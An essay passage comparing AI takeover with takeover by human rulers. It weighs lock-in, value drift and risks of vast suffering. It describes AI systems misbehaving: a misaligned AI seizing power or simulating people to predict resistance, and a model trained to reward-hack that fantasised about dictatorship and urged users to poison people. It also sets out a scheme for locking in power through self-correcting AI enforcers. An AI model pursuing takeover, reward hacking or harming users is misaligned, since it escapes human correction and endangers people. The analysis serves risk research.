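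A ruler could change his feelings more directly with drugs or surgery. MacAskill notes that people can already change their own preferences, though clumsily, by taking drugs, meditating or choosing different company, and he thinks neuroscience could eventually allow precise changes. Even a ruler with no wish to become cruel might dull his guilt and pity just to sleep better. He would then lose a safeguard against bad arguments, since someone whose theory implies that a whole class of people must die may still refuse to kill them because the killing sickens him. The same tools could make a callous ruler more compassionate, but he would have to want that first.

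A brain-computer link could let a ruler command his AI by thought and receive its answers the same way. People can often tell when someone is trying to persuade them, and they can be suspicious or walk away. He might lose that defence if the AI's advice felt like his own idea. It would also be harder to say who was ruling, because the link might settle disagreements between him and the AI before he noticed them. A link to other people's brains might do some good, since he would find it harder to torment someone whose pain he shared.

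*Uploading* means running a person's mind as software, if that turns out to be possible. Hunger, tiredness, touch, fear and many kinds of affection involve the body. An uploaded ruler would keep these feelings only if the software simulated them, and he could switch off the ones he disliked. Speed might also cut him off from people. If he thought 1,000 times faster than a biological brain, someone who took a minute to answer him would seem to take almost 17 hours. He would probably prefer the company of other software. MacAskill thinks digital people could modify themselves most easily, because anyone who understood their code well enough could edit their beliefs and preferences.

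An uploaded ruler could also copy himself. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a ruler would no longer need anyone unlike himself. But this arrangement might be less stable than it sounds, because selfish copies would still be rivals even if they were identical, and Stalin might have been especially unwilling to trust a copy of himself. The copies would also become less alike as they had different experiences, unless someone kept resetting them.

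Even if a ruler's mind stayed the same, his government could change as he left more and more decisions to AI agents. Someone who would sign an order to starve a city might relent if he had to watch, but agents carrying out a general policy might never show him the results. As the decisions became harder to follow, he might start approving them out of habit. A human takeover could gradually become an AI takeover this way without any AI rebelling.

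### Would death and heirs still limit him?

Death has ended many tyrannies, or at least given people a chance to end them. Stalin had a life-extension program, and the economist Bryan Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if it had worked, there was an 80 percent chance Stalin would still be ruling Russia. The podcast's next guest, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, disagreed.

A commenter on *Forever Leaders*, a forum post about rulers who don't age, cited data suggesting that immortal dictators would rule only about four years longer on average, because something other than old age usually removes them first. But the commenter added that dictators' time in power varies a lot, so the small average increase could hide a few who would rule for a very long time. Dictators are also getting older, according to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo, who reports that their average age has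 risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Dictators may be older because medicine has improved or because they have become better at avoiding removal.

An AI-empowered ruler would be even better at it, so the four-year figure is a poor guide. Suppose a dictator has an 8 percent chance of being overthrown each year and a 2 percent chance of dying. He lasts about 10 years on average, or 12.5 if he can't die. If a superintelligence cuts the chance of overthrow to 0.1 percent, he lasts about 48 years if he is mortal and 1,000 if he isn't. Immortality therefore adds far more years to a dictator's reign when he is unlikely to be overthrown.

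Another of Davidson's commenters saw some hope in heirs, who have a decent random chance of wanting things to go well for everyone. MacAskill expects technology to remove much of that randomness. Rulers would probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences, and they could design AI successors, and even their subjects, from scratch. He therefore thinks people in a future dictatorship would be much more likely to endorse their leader than to secretly hate him. A ruler who knew nobody would ever rebel wouldn't need to spy on anyone.

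### The technical case for permanence

Many people doubt that any regime could last for millions of years, since none has come close. *Lock-in* is a state in which nobody can any longer change a set of values or institutions, possibly for as long as civilization lasts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI with human-level abilities could make it possible. MacAskill explains their argument by imagining a dominant world power that wants to enforce a constitution forever:

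1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It makes every military and police AI obey the constitution, consult the first AI in unclear cases, and stop anyone from building AIs that are disloyal.
3. It stores copies of the first AI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

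MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. The same AI can also stay in office forever, so nobody has to find a successor.

Software can last this well because computers can correct copying errors. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks. If the computer always restores the bit to the value most copies have, it fails only when at least two copies are wrong. The chance is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion, and more copies would make it smaller.

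Error correction also preserves any mistakes the ruler made at the start. If the AI misunderstood his constitution, it would keep enforcing that misunderstanding. The scheme depends on alignment working, as do most human takeovers.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it. He had linked to informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's paper with Finnveden and Shulman is much more thorough, but it is still an argument about machines nobody has built.

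MacAskill adds that a ruler needn't have all of this ready on the day of the coup. If he can secure 10 years in power, he can use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. He also expects many of the things that have destabilized past regimes to disappear. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and once a civilization has invented nearly everything, no new invention can disrupt it. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in a slot.

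### Freeze or drift?

If a ruler could lock in his values and chose to, his present faults would last as long as his regime. MacAskill imagines a zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his religion, so that no evidence could change his mind. Some preferences could also be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a religious teacher and to keep having that wish. Max Planck thought that science usually progresses because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way, in which case a ruler who never died and never changed his values would end it.

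But if the ruler's values are free to change, they might become as strange as an AI's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the first advanced AIs to be a mess of badly connected parts, and expects their eventual goals to depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this sounds a lot like human minds. Most people can't get very far in resolving their conflicts, but a ruler who could edit his own brain could take the process as far as an AI could.

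Even small risks add up over a long reign. Suppose the ruler's values have a 1 percent chance each century of changing in a harmful and irreversible way. The chance that he avoids this for 10,000 years (100 centuries) is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The table shows how much a lower rate would help.

| Chance of a harmful, irreversible change per century | Regimes without one after 10,000 years | Regimes without one after a million years |
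|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 37 percent | Almost none |
| 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 0.005 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 99 percent | 37 percent |

If the chance of such a change in values stays constant from century to century, nearly every regime eventually undergoes one. But if the ruler could halve that chance every century, starting from 1 percent in the first, the chances would total at most 2 percent, and about 98 percent of regimes would never undergo one. This resembles escape velocity, except that the ruler is securing his values instead of his power.

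He could lower the rate by trying each change on a copy of himself and watching how the copy behaved, though he would have to decide what to do with the copies that went wrong. He could also alter one trait at a time, wait decades between large changes, and keep a backup of his old mind. But after a bad change, he might like his new values and see no reason to restore the backup.

He would therefore need a supervisor with the power to restore him. If the supervisor judged every change by his original values, it would reject improvements as well as disasters. An ancient king who saw nothing wrong with slavery might have appointed a supervisor that blocked abolition forever. If the supervisor's standards changed along with his, it might approve a long series of small steps that he would never have accepted all at once. If each version of the ruler kept 99 percent of the previous version's moral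 judgments and never returned to one it had dropped, he would have only about 37 percent of his original judgments left after 100 changes.

Supervised change still seems better than freezing all of a ruler's values or letting them all change freely, because a supervisor could forbid only the worst changes, such as losing all concern for other people. But the supervisor would have to be able to overrule the ruler. A ruler with unchecked control doesn't have to allow that, and would give up some of that control by doing so. Supervision is therefore easier to imagine in a government that shares power than in a dictatorship.

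### Would an AI's values last any better?

An AI that took over would already be software, so it could back up its goals and correct errors in them from the first day. Davidson's commenters discussed making an AI the world's guardian for a fixed term, and one attraction was that power couldn't corrupt a mind that never changed. They were much less willing to trust an AI that kept learning or improving itself. An AI that seized power would probably want to become more capable, and it would then face its own alignment problem of making sure its smarter successors shared its goals.

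Whether drift would improve the AI's values depends on what they were at the start. An AI that cares only about paperclips creates almost nothing of value, so a random change could hardly make things worse unless it made the AI cruel. But the change would rarely make things much better if only a small share of possible values are good. Drift could do far more harm if the AI started with roughly decent values. One commenter worried that an AI might care about people only because it had to get along with us, and would stop caring once it no longer had to.

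Drift also shrinks whatever advantage one kind of ruler has at the start. Suppose that we score what each ruler is doing with the future from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, and that the human starts at 60 and the AI at 80. After a harmful, irreversible change, either one scores 90. If both have a 1 percent chance of such a change per century, their average scores after 10,000 years are:

- human: 0.37 × 60 + 0.63 × 90 ≈ 79
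- AI: 0.37 × 80 + 0.63 × 90 ≈ 86

The human's lead has fallen from 20 points to 7. If the AI had frozen its values and only the human had drifted, they would be nearly tied, at 79 and 80. So a human ruler who starts with better values than an AI might lose most of that advantage unless he can preserve his values about as well as the AI can.

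## Which outcome is more likely to contain suffering on a vast scale?

If the best possible future is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0, a universe full of tormented minds is worth far less than 0, so even a small chance of it can outweigh everything else in the comparison.

Imagine a choice between certain extinction that leaves the universe empty (a severity of 100) and survival under a human ruler. Suppose survival has a 99 percent chance of a perfect future, which scores 0, and a 1 percent chance of an outcome one hundred times as bad as extinction, which scores 10,000. The expected severity of survival is

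0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100

so survival is no better than certain extinction. If the ruler wasted half the future in the good cases, a chance of about 0.5 percent would be enough.

This result depends heavily on the "one hundred times" figure. If suffering is exactly as bad as the same amount of happiness is good, as some people think, and misery takes as many resources to create as happiness, then the worst universe is worth about −100. Its severity is then 200, and a 1 percent chance of it adds only 2 points. For the severity to reach 10,000, suffering has to count about 100 times as much as happiness. Anyone who would turn down 99 days of bliss because they came with a day of the worst torture is using a ratio at least that high.

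The number of victims matters too. Vakus Drake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that a ruler who tortured his personal enemies forever would create an s-risk, because he would never have enough enemies. The length of the torture would partly make up for the small number of victims. If he tormented 10,000 people for a billion years, they would suffer for 10 trillion years in total. All the people who have ever lived have lived about 3 trillion years combined, assuming 100 billion people who lived 30 years on average. But 10,000 victims is still tiny compared with the population a galaxy could support, so suffering would dominate the long-run comparison only if it grew as civilization grew.

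### Sadism

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They worry about what such people could do with advanced AI or uploaded minds. A torturer could copy an uploaded victim and restore it from a backup whenever he liked, so death need not end the victim's suffering.

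Wealth and security wouldn't stop a sadist from causing suffering, because he wants the suffering itself. But he may not want an astronomical amount of it. If he enjoys watching his victims suffer, a thousand might satisfy him as well as a trillion, since he couldn't watch them all. A sadistic ruler could therefore make life under him horrific without affecting most of the galaxy.

### Revenge and eternal punishment

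A belief that people deserve to suffer could cause suffering much more widely than sadism. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* contrasts sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, with fanatics, who may think doing so is morally good. A fanatic may want wrongdoers to suffer wherever they live, even if he neither sees the punishment nor enjoys it.

To find out how common such beliefs are, Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who met their standards for reliable answers. They counted people as "consistent and concerning" only if they did three things:

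1. They agreed with a statement in favour of eternal punishment.
2. They chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain.
3. They said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

The results depended on the country and on the statement:

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14 percent | 19–25 percent |
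| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11 percent | 19–24 percent |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11 percent | 16–23 percent |

People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism, though the correlation was only 0.25.

Althaus and colleagues warn that the online samples didn't represent whole populations and that people answer abstract hypotheticals unreliably. Careless clicking probably can't explain the results on its own. The question about duration had 11 options, so someone answering at random would meet all three conditions about 4 percent of the time. But saying you would create hell has no consequences, and a person who has just pictured a child murderer may not mean it. The survey is weak evidence about what people would do with real power, though it suggests that the wish isn't limited to a few unusually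 cruel people.

Religion may explain some of these answers. In a Pew survey reported by Christianity Today (2021), 62 percent of American adults said they believed in hell. But believing that God runs a hell is very different from wanting to build one. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed building one, and they expect most would call it blasphemy. They worry more about a ruler who wants to make scripture come true. ISIS, for example, wasted resources defending the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. An overly sycophantic AI might even build the heaven and hell its user expected, without being asked.

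Secular people can want this kind of punishment too. China is mostly atheist or agnostic, yet it had one of the three highest rates. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy about making Hitler suffer.

Suppose that 10 percent of possible rulers want eternal punishment and that one in ten of those would carry it out. That gives a 1 percent chance, the same as in the opening example. But the outcome might not be a hundred times as bad as extinction, because its value depends heavily on what share of people the ruler tortures. Suppose he filled the galaxy with people, made 99 percent of them perfectly happy and tortured the rest. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, the future would be worth 99 − 100 = −1, only slightly worse than an empty universe. If he tortured 10 percent, it would be worth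 90 − 1,000 = −910.

### Ideologies that treat outsiders as worthless

Some ideologies condemn nearly everyone who doesn't share them. Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as complete certainty combined with a division of humanity into good "us" and evil "them" and a willingness to use any means. They estimate that fanatical actors have caused about 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 69 percent of the total, while democracies have caused less than 3 percent. They guess that 500 million to a billion people alive today are fanatics, but say the number depends heavily on how strictly one defines fanaticism.

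In the forum discussion of their work, an Indonesian sociologist objected that societies that consider themselves rational and free also support mass killing. The sociologist's example was the murder of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged. One author replied that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven the killings. That may be true, but if an atrocity by a liberal state's allies counts as fanatical because of the hatred behind it, the link between fanaticism and atrocity is partly true by definition. The example also suggests that a ruler from a liberal society wouldn't necessarily be safe.

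A ruler who treats outsiders as worthless would cause endless suffering only if he kept his enemies alive or kept finding new ones. If he killed them all, he would have nobody left to torment. Althaus and colleagues suggest that he might keep finding enemies through *purity spirals*, in which followers compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and denouncing more people, as happened in Mao's Cultural Revolution. They admit the idea is speculative, and a ruler whose AI does all the work could ignore his followers' demands, though he would be more dangerous if he shared their zeal.

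Reflection might not help, because a fanatic's ideal version of himself could be more devout and less willing to doubt. An AI that tried to give him what he would want after reflection might still build the same hell.

### Minds used as tools

Indifference can cause suffering on a vast scale, even without hatred. Althaus and colleagues say that factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, though hardly anyone wants those animals to suffer. A ruler might treat digital workers with the same indifference. If he ran a million billion of them and each spent 1 percent of its time in pain, about 10 trillion would be in pain at any moment, more than a thousand times today's human population.

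This seems to be the most likely way for a human ruler to cause an s-risk, since it would require only the indifference most people show toward farm animals. The suffering would probably be less intense than if he inflicted it deliberately, but the amount would grow with his economy.

Still, digital workers might feel nothing, and a superintelligence might be able to design ones that enjoyed their work. Farmers have to use animals that evolved to feel pain, but a ruler could have his workers designed from scratch. The risk of suffering would be greater if he used uploaded people, who might keep their full ability to suffer.

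A misaligned AI could also cause suffering as a by-product. It might run huge numbers of smaller AIs to build its factories, or simulate people to predict how they would resist. A detailed enough simulation of a frightened person might really be frightened. An AI that wanted only paperclips wouldn't give up any of them to prevent this suffering, while many human rulers would make a small sacrifice if they knew about the problem. But a human ruler may want a galaxy full of minds for other reasons, which would give him more opportunities to mistreat them. It isn't clear which ruler would cause more suffering in this way.

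### Threats and conflict between AIs

The main concern of one agenda on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page is the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AIs. For example, an AI could make a threat like Alice's to mistreat the animals Bob cared about. If a rival thought the threat was a bluff and refused to give in, the AI might carry it out so that others would believe its next threat.

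Such a threat works only on someone who cares about minds. There would be no point in threatening a paperclip-loving AI with torture, because it would care only about its paperclips. So the most dangerous conflict is probably one in which at least one side has decent values. Once a single AI or person controls the world, there are no rivals left on Earth to threaten, so the danger is greatest during the struggle for power or if several winners divide the world between them. (Human co-rulers could threaten each other as well.)

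### Spite learned in training

An AI could also want to harm others as an end in itself, not as a means to something else. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as a terminal preference of this kind: a preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions.

Training might produce spite by accident. Suppose developers train AIs in a two-player game and keep those that score highest relative to their opponents. An AI can then do equally well by gaining a point or by making its opponent lose one, so it may learn to value its opponent's losses. Macé and colleagues suggest avoiding this kind of selection and filtering out human feedback that rewards spite.

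Spite makes fights more attractive. Suppose an AI's satisfaction equals its own resources minus *s* times its rival's, where *s* measures how spiteful it is. A fight destroys 30 units of each side's resources. If *s* is 0, the AI loses 30 units of satisfaction. If *s* is 0.5, it loses only 15, and if *s* is 1, it loses nothing. Macé and colleagues add that spite makes winning more rewarding, because the loser ends up with less.

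Removing spite from an AI could backfire, because other AIs might offer it worse deals if it seemed less willing to retaliate. Macé and colleagues still think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. They expect reducing it to matter most if alignment fails, because an AI with the right values is less likely to need a safeguard against cruelty.

Emergent misalignment can look like malice too. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to cheat on harmless tasks such as writing poetry. One of them, GPT-4.1, then fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. This is far from a lasting wish to torture people, but indifference to people wouldn't lead an AI to recommend poisoning them.

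### Near-misses and the danger of better alignment

Tomasik highlights *near-misses*, in which an AI cares about minds but gets a detail wrong. An AI might want people to live forever but give no weight to pain, and so keep them alive in agony. Or it might want to preserve human life as history books describe it, and so recreate every war and plague.

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (2022), a forum post, argues that accidentally creating an AI that maximizes suffering is "vanishingly unlikely". The post reasons that if describing a utopia takes 10,000 yes-or-no choices, describing a hell takes almost the same 10,000, with the choice between seeking and avoiding suffering reversed. Developers who can get only a few of these choices right will create neither, and those who can get them all right will create a utopia. They would create a hell by accident only if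 they got nearly everything right except that one choice.

That range may be narrow, but developers might have to pass through it on the way to success. The danger depends on whether they build a superintelligence while they are in it. A near-miss can also cause terrible suffering even if the AI isn't trying to create as much of it as possible.

Better alignment can therefore make vast suffering more likely and extinction less likely. In this invented example, a near-miss has a severity of 1,000, a future without any minds has a severity of 100, and every other outcome has a severity of 0.

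| Alignment | Chance that the AI cares about minds | Chance of a ruinous mistake if it does | Chance of a near-miss | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 percent | 50 percent | 0.5 percent | 104 |
| Nearly good | 60 percent | 10 percent | 6 percent | 100 |
| Excellent | 99 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 2 |

Going from poor to nearly good alignment cuts the chance of an empty future from 99 to 40 percent, but hardly reduces the expected severity, because near-misses become twelve times as likely. Almost all the benefit comes from improving alignment beyond that point. This gives people a reason to worry about alignment work if they expect progress to stop halfway, but not if they expect it to succeed.

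Even excellent alignment can be dangerous, because a would-be dictator also needs AI that does what it is told. Althaus and colleagues think the worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI rather than from misaligned AI. Developers could train an AI to refuse to create extreme suffering on a vast scale no matter who asked, but a ruler who controlled the training could remove that refusal.

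An AI that cares about people also gives its enemies something to threaten. In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed *surrogate goals* to deal with this. Developers would make an AI care about something worthless, such as a particular digital token, as much as it cares about preventing torture. An enemy could then get just as much by threatening to delete the token, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This works only if the enemy believes the AI cares about the token.

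### Would an alien AI have any reason to be cruel?

Sadism, revenge and religious hatred are human motives. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have none of them, so it might kill everyone but wouldn't keep people alive to torment them. For someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, this is a good reason to prefer takeover by that kind of AI to takeover by a cruel person.

But an AI that learned from human writing may not be alien. It could pick up human vices along with human concepts, and Althaus and colleagues worry that some AIs might inherit their creators' fanatical values. This is a problem for people who prefer AI takeover, because Davidson's case depends on misaligned AIs being similar enough to humans to create a lot of value, while the argument that they wouldn't be cruel depends on them being too different from us. Both could be true only if AIs learned our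 kindness without our cruelty. Developers aim for that, but if an AI seized power, they would have failed in at least one respect.

An AI with no reason to be cruel may also have no reason to prevent suffering. Deliberate torture seems more likely under a human ruler, but suffering as a by-product of other activities could be just as common under an AI, and nobody with power would object. Tomasik put the chance that human control would lead to less suffering at 52 percent, but he counted democracies as human control. If dictators are more likely than democracies to cause vast suffering, a takeover by a few people would be worse than that figure suggests, and perhaps worse than an AI takeover.

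### Is extinction better than some human rulers?

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* goes further and argues that extinction would be better than letting most governments, most members of the public or most powerful people choose a superintelligence's goals. It puts the chance of an eternal dystopia at over 90 percent under a plan in which humanity uses a limited AI to halt dangerous research and decides on its goals later. If that is right, a severity of just over 111 would make extinction preferable even if the other 10 percent of futures were perfect, so the dystopia wouldn't have to be a hundred times as bad as extinction.

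So the argument depends mainly on the 90 percent figure, and the post doesn't show how that figure was derived. It claims that non-secular countries would want billions of people tortured forever. In the survey by Althaus and colleagues, between about a tenth and a quarter of respondents in each country consistently answered in favour of creating hell, and many of them may not have meant it.

The post favors leaving the decision to a small group of altruistic people who know a lot of philosophy, probably from its own community. A commenter replied that "I wouldn't abuse power" is such an old lie that we evolved to believe it. Anyone who thinks most people's values are worse than extinction needs a very good reason to believe their friends are an exception.

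One of Davidson's commenters thought that extinction is worse than almost anything else, but made an exception for eternal torture. Someone with this view and someone who prefers extinction to a cruel ruler may agree about which outcomes are worst and disagree only about how likely they are.

Tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil* (2026), considers whether it would be better for the world to end than for an authoritarian to control a superintelligence, but declines to choose, for two reasons. First, a worldwide halt to superintelligence research would need the Chinese government's support, and making "no authoritarians" a condition could lose that support and doom everyone. Second, people don't have to decide now. During a halt, they could keep opposing authoritarians, and those who later decide whether to end the halt will know more.

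Tetraspace also considers whether an authoritarian could align a superintelligence. Alignment takes careful work, and people who fear their boss may hide bad news. Stalin backed Lysenko's false theories about farming, and harvests didn't improve. But he also hired competent physicists, who built an atomic bomb.

A person who would rather die than live under a torturer is choosing for themselves, but someone who chooses extinction for humanity is also choosing for billions of people who might prefer to take the risk. Extinction might not prevent vast suffering anyway, since the AI that caused it could create other minds that suffer.

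## Is rule by a small group better than rule by one person?

A human takeover could leave a small group in charge rather than one person. In one ending of AI 2027, a committee of company leaders and officials controls the superintelligence, and a real takeover could put a company's board or a president's inner circle in the same position. If ten people share power, one member's extreme wishes affect less of the world, and members who want different things can trade. They can also restrain each other, since a co-ruler with power of his own can object to a stupid plan. Forethought worries that someone who seizes power alone may have only yes-men around him, all completely dependent on him.

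### One ruler or ten

Suppose that each possible ruler has a 10 percent chance of caring about the general good after reflection, and would then use everything he controls to make as many lives as possible go well. All other rulers spend everything on themselves. With one ruler, there is a 10 percent chance that all resources serve the general good. With ten independent rulers who each get a tenth, the chance that at least one of them cares is

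1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Usually only one or two of the ten would care about the general good, and they would control only 10 or 20 percent of the resources. The expected share of resources that serves the general good is still 10 percent, so ten rulers are no better than one if the value of the future is proportional to that share.

Sharing power does help if the first resources do more good than later ones. If value grows with the square root of the share of resources, a tenth of the resources achieves about 32 percent of the possible value. On average, ten rulers then achieve 25 percent, while one ruler still achieves 10 percent. A total utilitarian would reject this assumption, because they value a second galaxy full of happy people as much as the first.

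The result also depends on how the ten make decisions. They could divide the resources and each use their share independently, or vote on how to use everything.

| Arrangement | Chance that caring rulers control anything | Chance that they control everything | Their average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Ten rulers who divide resources equally | 65 percent | One in ten billion | 10 percent |
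| Ten rulers who decide everything by majority | 0.015 percent | 0.015 percent | 0.015 percent |

Majority voting does so badly because at least six of the ten would have to care. Forethought similarly warns that majorities in general may ban something they have little use for, even if a minority values it highly.

### Buying distant galaxies

Trade could raise the average share well above 10 percent. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes trade that is "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. Neither changes the other's mind, but both think the deal makes the world better. Ord also counts trades in which only one side has a moral motive, such as Victoria paying someone to give up meat.

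Selfish rulers might give up distant resources for little in return in such a trade. Suppose ten rulers split 100 units of resources equally, so that each has 1 unit near Earth and 9 far away. Nine are selfish and value a distant unit only a hundredth as much as a nearby one, because they will never travel that far. The tenth cares about the general good and doesn't mind where happy people live.

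She offers to split her nearby unit equally among the other nine in exchange for all their distant units. Each of them would give up 9 distant units, which he values at 0.09 of a nearby unit, and receive a ninth of a nearby unit, or about 0.11. They should all accept, which would leave her with 90 percent of all the units.

If several rulers care about the general good, they can make the same offer together. So whenever at least one of the ten cares, at least 90 percent of resources go to the general good. The average share rises from 10 percent under one ruler to about 59 percent under ten. If nothing else has value, the expected severity of the takeover falls from 90 to about 41. A lone selfish ruler would never make this trade, because he already owns everything anyone could offer him.

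### What the trade requires

The example works because the sellers have little use for distant resources. A ruler who wants a copy of himself in every galaxy, or more monuments than his rivals, would demand much more in return. He might also bid against the caring ruler. If three of the nine selfish rulers wanted distant galaxies for copies of themselves and offered as much as she did, she would end up with 22.5 percent of everything instead of 90 percent.

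Forethought thinks such wishes may become more common as people get richer, because their other wants will already be satisfied. Rulers who all want as much as possible could still look for something that suits several of them at once, such as a blissful and wise society. But even if two rulers found a use of resources almost perfect for both, each would only double what they had. Ten rulers could gain at most tenfold, and only by finding something nearly ideal by ten different standards.

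The rulers must also be able to enforce their agreements. Ord suggests that people who make moral trades could put money in escrow and lose it if they broke the deal. World rulers have no court above them to hold the money, and a ruler who sells a galaxy might change his mind during the millions of years it takes to reach it. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts ironclad. Rose Hadshar of Forethought told the podcast host Qureshi that AI might be able to enforce deals forever, though she wasn't sure this was technically possible. She thought this was dangerous because a few powerful states could use such a deal to divide up the universe permanently.

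Buyers must also trust that they are paying for something that wouldn't have happened anyway. Ord notes that a person who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Similarly, a ruler could announce plans for a horrible world he didn't want and wait for offers. Ord expects people to stop making offers if they come to believe the offers do more harm than good. That is less reassuring when the ruler may go ahead with the horrible world if nobody pays.

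### A sadist among the ten

If each possible ruler also has a 10 percent chance of being a sadist, the figures in the table apply to sadists too. With one ruler, there is a 10 percent chance that a sadist controls everything. With ten rulers who divide resources equally, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one sadist controls a tenth of the resources. In both cases, sadists control 10 percent of resources on average.

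Dividing power could therefore increase cruelty if the number of victims a sadist wants doesn't grow with his resources. Suppose each ruler has a one-in-ten chance of being a sadist, and each sadist wants 1,000 victims. One ruler would then have 100 victims on average, and ten rulers would have 1,000 in total. If a sadist instead wants as many victims as his resources allow, the average is the same for one ruler or ten, but with ten rulers it is extremely unlikely that the whole galaxy would be used for torture.

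A sadist, or anyone else who doesn't care about the victims, could also use threats. Suppose he owns a tenth of all resources and threatens to use a tenth of his share to create torment unless the caring ruler hands over her galaxies. That is only 1 percent of all resources, but Forethought notes that it would make the whole future worse than nothing if suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness.

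If the caring ruler gives in to a threat, nobody suffers, but she loses what she gained from trade. Her concern for others makes her the easiest ruler to extort and probably also unwilling to make such threats. So the advantage of having one caring ruler among the ten depends heavily on whether the group can prevent extortion.

One solution is to let each ruler use his share as he likes but allow any of the others to forbid torture. If half of all possible rulers would object to torture, the chance that a group of ten contains no objector is only about 0.1 percent. The veto would have to be narrow, because a sadist who could veto anything might block every decision until the others gave him what he wanted. Forethought isn't sure that the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents such threats, or that the system would be stable if they did. Existing laws against blackmail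 and extortion don't rule out every threat of this kind, which suggests that it is hard to define which threats to ban.

### Ten people from the same place

The 65 percent figure assumes that the rulers' values are independent. But people who take over the world together are more likely to come from one company, party or family. They may have chosen each other because they agree, and they may all ask the same AI for advice.

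Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the ten rulers are so alike that either all or none care about the general good, and a 50 percent chance that they are independent. The chance that at least one cares falls from 65 to 38 percent. With the trade in the example, the expected severity is about 66, compared with 41 for ten independent rulers and 90 for one ruler.

Similarity also makes the group less likely to include a sadist, so it isn't clearly bad by itself. But all ten members took part in the takeover, and Davidson thinks people willing to do that are more likely to have dark traits. If this cuts each member's chance of caring from 10 to 2 percent, and the members are independent, the chance that at least one cares is only 18 percent. A lone ruler who took power the same way would have a 2 percent chance of caring, so the group would still be better in this respect.

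Similar rulers may also have less to trade. Forethought imagines two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods, and a third who cares mainly about the environment. Either believer could probably make a better deal with the environmentalist than with the other believer, even though the two believers seem to have more in common. Neither believer can offer the other a use of resources that serves both gods. Ten officials from one party who agree about everything except the correct form of its ideology might also have little to trade.

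The members of a small group might not correct each other's mistakes. Forethought suggests that a group with a uniform ideology, such as officials from the same presidential administration, could end up much like a dictator surrounded by yes-men.

### Would the group stay a group?

A member of the group who wanted to get rid of the others would once have needed the support of soldiers and officials, but Forethought warns that AI loyal to a single person could replace them. Hadshar told Qureshi that organisations might replace their staff with AI loyal to a few people at the top, then go through struggles in which one faction defeats another. A commenter on Forethought's work on coups similarly said that would-be plotters' alliances can easily break, even with people they thought were on their side.

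Even a small yearly risk that one member overthrows the rest would add up over a long reign. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of an overthrow would be 64 percent within 50 years and 87 percent within a century. The winner would have little reason to share power again.

A power struggle within the group would also favor its most ruthless members. Suppose each of ten members has a 10 percent chance of being a sadist, sadists are the most ruthless, and the most ruthless member always wins. If the group collapses, there is a 65 percent chance that a sadist ends up in sole control, compared with 10 percent if the ruler were chosen at random. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because someone who seized power alone may also have won a ruthless contest. Still, a group that is likely to collapse could be worse than one ruler from the start.

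Whether the rulers try to overthrow each other depends partly on what they want. Forethought argues that countries should prefer a guaranteed 80 percent of vast resources to an 80 percent chance of getting all of them. A ruler whose wants are easy to satisfy should likewise prefer a guaranteed tenth of the galaxy to a fight for more. But for a ruler who wants as many copies of himself as possible, a 20 percent chance of the whole galaxy is worth twice as much as a guaranteed tenth, so the rulers who are hardest to trade with are also the most tempted to attack.

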